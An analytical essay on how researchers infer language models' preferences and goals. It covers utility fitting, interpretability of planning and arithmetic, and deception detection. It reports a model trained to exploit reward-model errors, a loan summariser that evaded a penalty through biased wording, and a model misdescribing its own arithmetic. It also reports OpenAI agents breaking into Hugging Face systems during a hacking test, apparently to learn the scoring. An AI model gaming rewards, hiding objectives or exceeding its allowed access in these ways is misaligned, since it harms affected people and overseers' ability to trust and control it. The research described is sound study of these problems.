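Researchers can ask a language model what it would choose, even though it has no single task like collecting a coin. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two events at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

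They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They treated the utility of an event *x* as a random number with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a number into a probability by way of the normal curve. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. The fitted means rank all 500 events, and the researchers checked the ranking against choices they had not used to fit it.

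The fit was better for larger and more capable models. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three events, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues infer that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent with scale.

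Random answers would not have produced this coherence, but a consistent ranking can have many sources. A model could be just as consistent if it answered every question as a sensible person in its training data would, or if it had learned a general idea of good and bad news. Many of the events are ones that no language model could receive or bring about, so a model's answers about them cannot have come from pursuing them.

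Some of the most striking results depend heavily on the fitted curve. Mazeika and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculate such rates by assuming that the utility of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted for each country. Suppose that doubling the number of lives adds only 0.1 to a model's utility, so that multiplying the number by ten adds 0.33. If the model also assigns one Japanese life 0.33 more utility than one American life, the exchange rate is ten to one. With the variances used above, however, it would choose the Japanese life over the American one only 63% of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model has a strong preference between countries, or that it has a weak one and its utility rises little with the number of lives.

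Critics of such methods worry that the answers depend on how the researcher asks. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typing errors, changing the labels from "A" and "B" to others such as "Red" and "Blue", and placing the questions after long passages of computer code. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings stayed much the same.

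The order of the options is a harder problem, because combining both orders can hide its effect. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time when it is *x* and 70% of the time when it is *y*. It then picks *x* 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, or 60% on average. The fitted utilities correctly describe a slight preference for *x*, but they predict the model's choice in each order poorly, because position affects the choice more than content does.

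*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds both coherence and this kind of weakness in choices between investment portfolios. The models rarely chose in cycles, and they respected basic relations between risk and return. But they often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the researchers swapped the labels or positions, even though neither should have made a difference.

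That work also points out that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), it picks the token by the same formula McFadden used for commuters. The formula was an as-if model of commuters, but it describes the last step of the network's actual procedure, with the network's scores for the tokens in place of utilities. This doesn't make the scores utilities in any richer sense, because the network also uses the formula when it fills in the name of a capital city.

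### From answers to actions

The main question in predicting what a language model will do as an agent is whether utilities fitted to its answers carry over to its actions. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities carried over fairly well to this new question format, but the models were still answering hypothetical questions rather than acting.

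Researchers have since tried harder tests. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a model the same writing task twice and changes only the reward for success, which is something the model ranked either high or low. Judges who don't know which reward was on offer then rate the work. If the fitted utilities motivated the model, it should write better for the reward it ranked higher, but the preferences did not reliably work as incentives. The paper also describes another 2026 study, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

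Unlike effort on an unrelated task, advice and refusals resemble the original questions, because all three involve the model evaluating something in words. The pattern is therefore consistent with the fitted utilities describing how a model judges outcomes but not what drives its work. However, rewards would also have no effect on a model that always wrote as well as it could, whatever it preferred.

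The size of the gap between stated preferences and actual choices depends partly on how researchers elicit the preferences, an effect *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines. A small gap under one method is therefore weak evidence that the utilities will predict behaviour in general.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' answers to questions with their play in games where a model can gain at the expense of others or the environment. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, it separates what an agent values from how it turns those values into choices. It estimates both from the agent's moves. When the language models had no instructions to adopt a particular character, their play suggested less concern for others and the environment than their answers did, and they favoured their own payoff more strongly than models fitted to those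 answers predicted.

The researchers also told models to adopt characters with particular priorities. The instructions produced broadly different priorities, but the strength of those priorities varied between games and between language models. The researchers predicted new moves less accurately when they assumed a model had exactly the priorities its instructions described than when they estimated its priorities from its play. This was true even when they re-estimated how the model made its choices. Agents with similar priorities could also act differently, because some planned better, chose more consistently or reacted more to earlier moves. The estimates leave out what each agent expects the others to do, so a model that wrongly expected its opponents to cheat could look selfish when it was only being cautious.

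## What evidence from inside a system adds

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network while it runs and change any of them to see what happens, which nobody can do with a shopper. Economists disagreed about whether brain data belonged in their theory, but an engineer who can't predict what a trained system will do by observing its behaviour has good reason to look inside it. Whether she can find the system's goal there depends partly on what it means to have a goal. Thought experiments by two philosophers, both published in 1981, suggest different answers.

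### Dennett's Martians and Block's machine

Dennett's intentional stance is the method of treating a system as a rational agent. On his view, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing that goal to it. In his essay *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who know so much physics that they can predict everything people do without ascribing any thoughts to them. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers. But they may not see that many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that they would miss a real pattern, so someone could know a mechanism completely and still overlook what its behaviour is for.

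An obvious objection is that anything can count as having goals on this view. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way adds no predictive power, because we could already predict that it would stay put.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give the objection a mathematical form. Their result is like the one about utility functions but covers beliefs as well as goals. An observer can describe any system as believing it is in some environment and choosing the actions most likely to bring about some event there. The description may be trivial, such as one in which the system believes it will succeed whatever it does, and most systems fit several descriptions. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides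 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to making agency depend on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system. Dennett can answer that whether a description's predictions come true doesn't depend on the observer who chose it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds conversations. Its programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as its programmers could, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own. If he is right, we could know everything about how a system would behave and still not know whether it thinks.

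One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If a person can say 1,000 sensible things at each turn, a 20-turn conversation requires 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ stored replies, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block accepts this, because his point about what intelligence is only requires the machine to be conceivable. But a real program of modest size that converses well on almost any subject can't be looking up whole conversations, so its behaviour and size together rule out at least one procedure.

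Block's machine also shows when looking inside would be useless. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suppose that some of the stored replies are lies. The machine retrieves each reply from a separate, unrelated place, so someone who had located a hundred lies would be no better at finding the next. Evidence from inside a system helps with new cases only if they share a mechanism with the old ones.

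Dennett has no reason to reject evidence from inside a system. His test concerns what the system would do in all sorts of situations. An observer usually sees only a few of them, and knowing the mechanism can help her predict what the system would do in the rest.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The network behaved as if it planned. For instance, it solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move. But a collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

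Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and acts under their influence. They guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: which way it would next push a box off the square, and from which side the player would next enter it. To check, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait.

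A network may contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. The network normally took the short route. They then added two patterns to the network's activity: the one their probes associated with "never", on squares along the short route, and the one for the first step of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

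| Layer of the network | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is much stronger evidence of a plan than good play is, because when the researchers altered what they took to be the plan, the network carried out the altered version.

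Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights of another network with the same design. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets, and extends them a square or so at a time until they meet. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens it, so another can take over. When two routes compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 internal channels as carrying plans. When they erased what these channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10%.

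They also found that earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Using such a probe to change the player's next move succeeded 21% of the time, while directly changing the channels for the player's movement succeeded 53% of the time. An accurate probe can therefore be a poor guide to what the network uses.

Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the network's plan channels that measured a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so an observer would naturally infer that the network tries to keep its routes short. The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to make it take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, after which a network trained on 10 × 10 grids solved a 40 × 40 level.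 Someone who had only watched it play ordinary levels would have had no reason to expect either change to work.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal optimisation. Their evidence is more specific about how the network searches than about which goal it pursues. In the levels it played, targets were red squares, so "get boxes onto targets" and "join boxes to red squares" describe the same search. Researchers could distinguish between these descriptions by changing the colours, as others did with the yellow gem and the red line.

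### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Researchers studying Sokoban found something close to the procedure they were looking for. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, to learn whether they do arithmetic by a general method, such as subtracting column by column, or remember the answers. They found that the models did neither.

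The researchers gave the models questions such as "226 − 68 =". They located the parts of a model's activity that mattered to its answers by replacing them with activity from other questions. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one was highly active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the numbers in that range.

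No such rule gives the answer by itself, but several together can. Suppose other neurons boost results between 140 and 165, even results, and results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 satisfies all four rules. The network adds up the support for each number instead of crossing numbers out, so it can still be right when one rule fails.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions the rule applied to, and by less on other questions. It fell much further when they switched off neurons for several of the rules relevant to a question. One model gave almost no correct answers after they switched off 25 neurons per layer.

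The account explains mistakes less well. On average, more rules applied to the questions a model got wrong, although the researchers had expected errors where too few rules applied. The rules gave the right answer slightly less support on those questions. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, and 9% of the important neurons fitted none of them. They warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

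In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The description "it answers as if it subtracted" is accurate for most of the questions in these studies. But someone who knows the rules the system uses can choose which neurons to switch off to make a particular answer wrong, and has reason to doubt that the skill will extend to arbitrarily long numbers.

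### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a model's goal, rather than a procedure such as a plan for moving boxes or a way of subtracting. The researchers taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about. This gave the researchers some reason to describe its objective as pleasing reward models, and not just as a list of habits.

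Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | All three |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, giving the model unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The result is encouraging for audits, but it doesn't measure how much the internal evidence contributed, because the same teams also had the training data. With only one team in the other group, differences in skill or luck may also have affected the result. The researchers could check the teams' answers against the objective they had planted, but no such check exists for a model that picked up a goal by accident.

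### Whether a probe can find a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is always a definite goal to find. In their example, a mouse heading for cheese in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers who train a probe to detect "wants cheese" must first decide which of these to count, so the probe depends on their prior model of goals as much as a measure of behaviour does.

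They add that different systems, and even one system at different times, may pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence that the goals were absent. Suppose a two-layer linear network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. The weights 2 and 3 give the same output as 1 and 6, or −2 and −3, but a classifier may not detect any similarity between these pairs. Anyone who knows how the layers combine can multiply each pair and get 6. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind. The Sokoban researchers could also examine the network's activity on particular boards and intervene in it, which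 these classifiers could not do.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about definitions is harder to answer. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model of agents fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. A critic can accept that researchers choose the categories and still insist that the results are objective. Bush and colleagues chose to look for directions on squares, but their choice didn't make the network take the long route. Researchers could use a similar experiment to distinguish a mouse that tracks smell from one that tracks colour, but they would have to decide what "really" wanting cheese means before they could say which mouse does.

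### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a further difficulty. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so we can learn something about its beliefs from its actions. But we may know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model, and many combinations of the two will fit what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem for people, but a language model's apparent beliefs can also change with a few words of context.

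One example comes from a test of honesty. The instructions tell a model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House and that there has been a breach. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and described itself snapping to attention. The test would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing in scenarios from this test, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

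In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. This time they found it very hard to get the model to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the instruction had probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case its false answer wasn't a lie. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that the model was merely obeying.

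These ambiguities also affect evidence from inside a system. To train a probe to detect deception, researchers need examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. If most of the "deceptive" examples are actually role-play, the probe may learn to detect role-play instead. Labels were easy to get in Sokoban because anyone could see where each box went later in the level, but no comparable later event shows whether a model meant to mislead someone.

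Researchers can get better labels by changing what a model is likely to believe and checking whether its answers change to match. They can also look for a simple trigger inside it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, which earned more reward for favouring certain nationalities but was penalised for mentioning them. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to evade the penalty or have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The summaries look the same either way, but only a model that was planning would be likely to change them on learning that the penalty had been removed.

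### What models write about their reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Smith and colleagues accept that if a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, researchers can generally label the example as deceptive. But they warn that labelling every other example as honest would miss any deception that a model carries out without writing about it. The models of 2025 struggled to carry out complicated schemes without spelling them out, so finding no stated intent to deceive was somewhat reassuring, but Smith and colleagues expect this to change as models improve.

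A written explanation can also sound sincere and be wrong, as with the model whose explanation described carrying the one. In that case, researchers could compare the explanation with what the network had done. They can rarely make that comparison for a long series of actions by many agents.

In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the computer systems of the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored, and not by stealing the answers.

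This kind of evidence is better than the break-in alone, which fits both motives. If agents write that they want to understand the scoring and then examine the scoring program while ignoring answers they could have taken, their actions support their words. But they might want to understand the scoring only to get a higher score, or because they thought this was part of the task. An investigator could test these explanations by giving similar agents the scoring rules at the start, in a sealed copy of the test, and seeing whether they still tried to break out.
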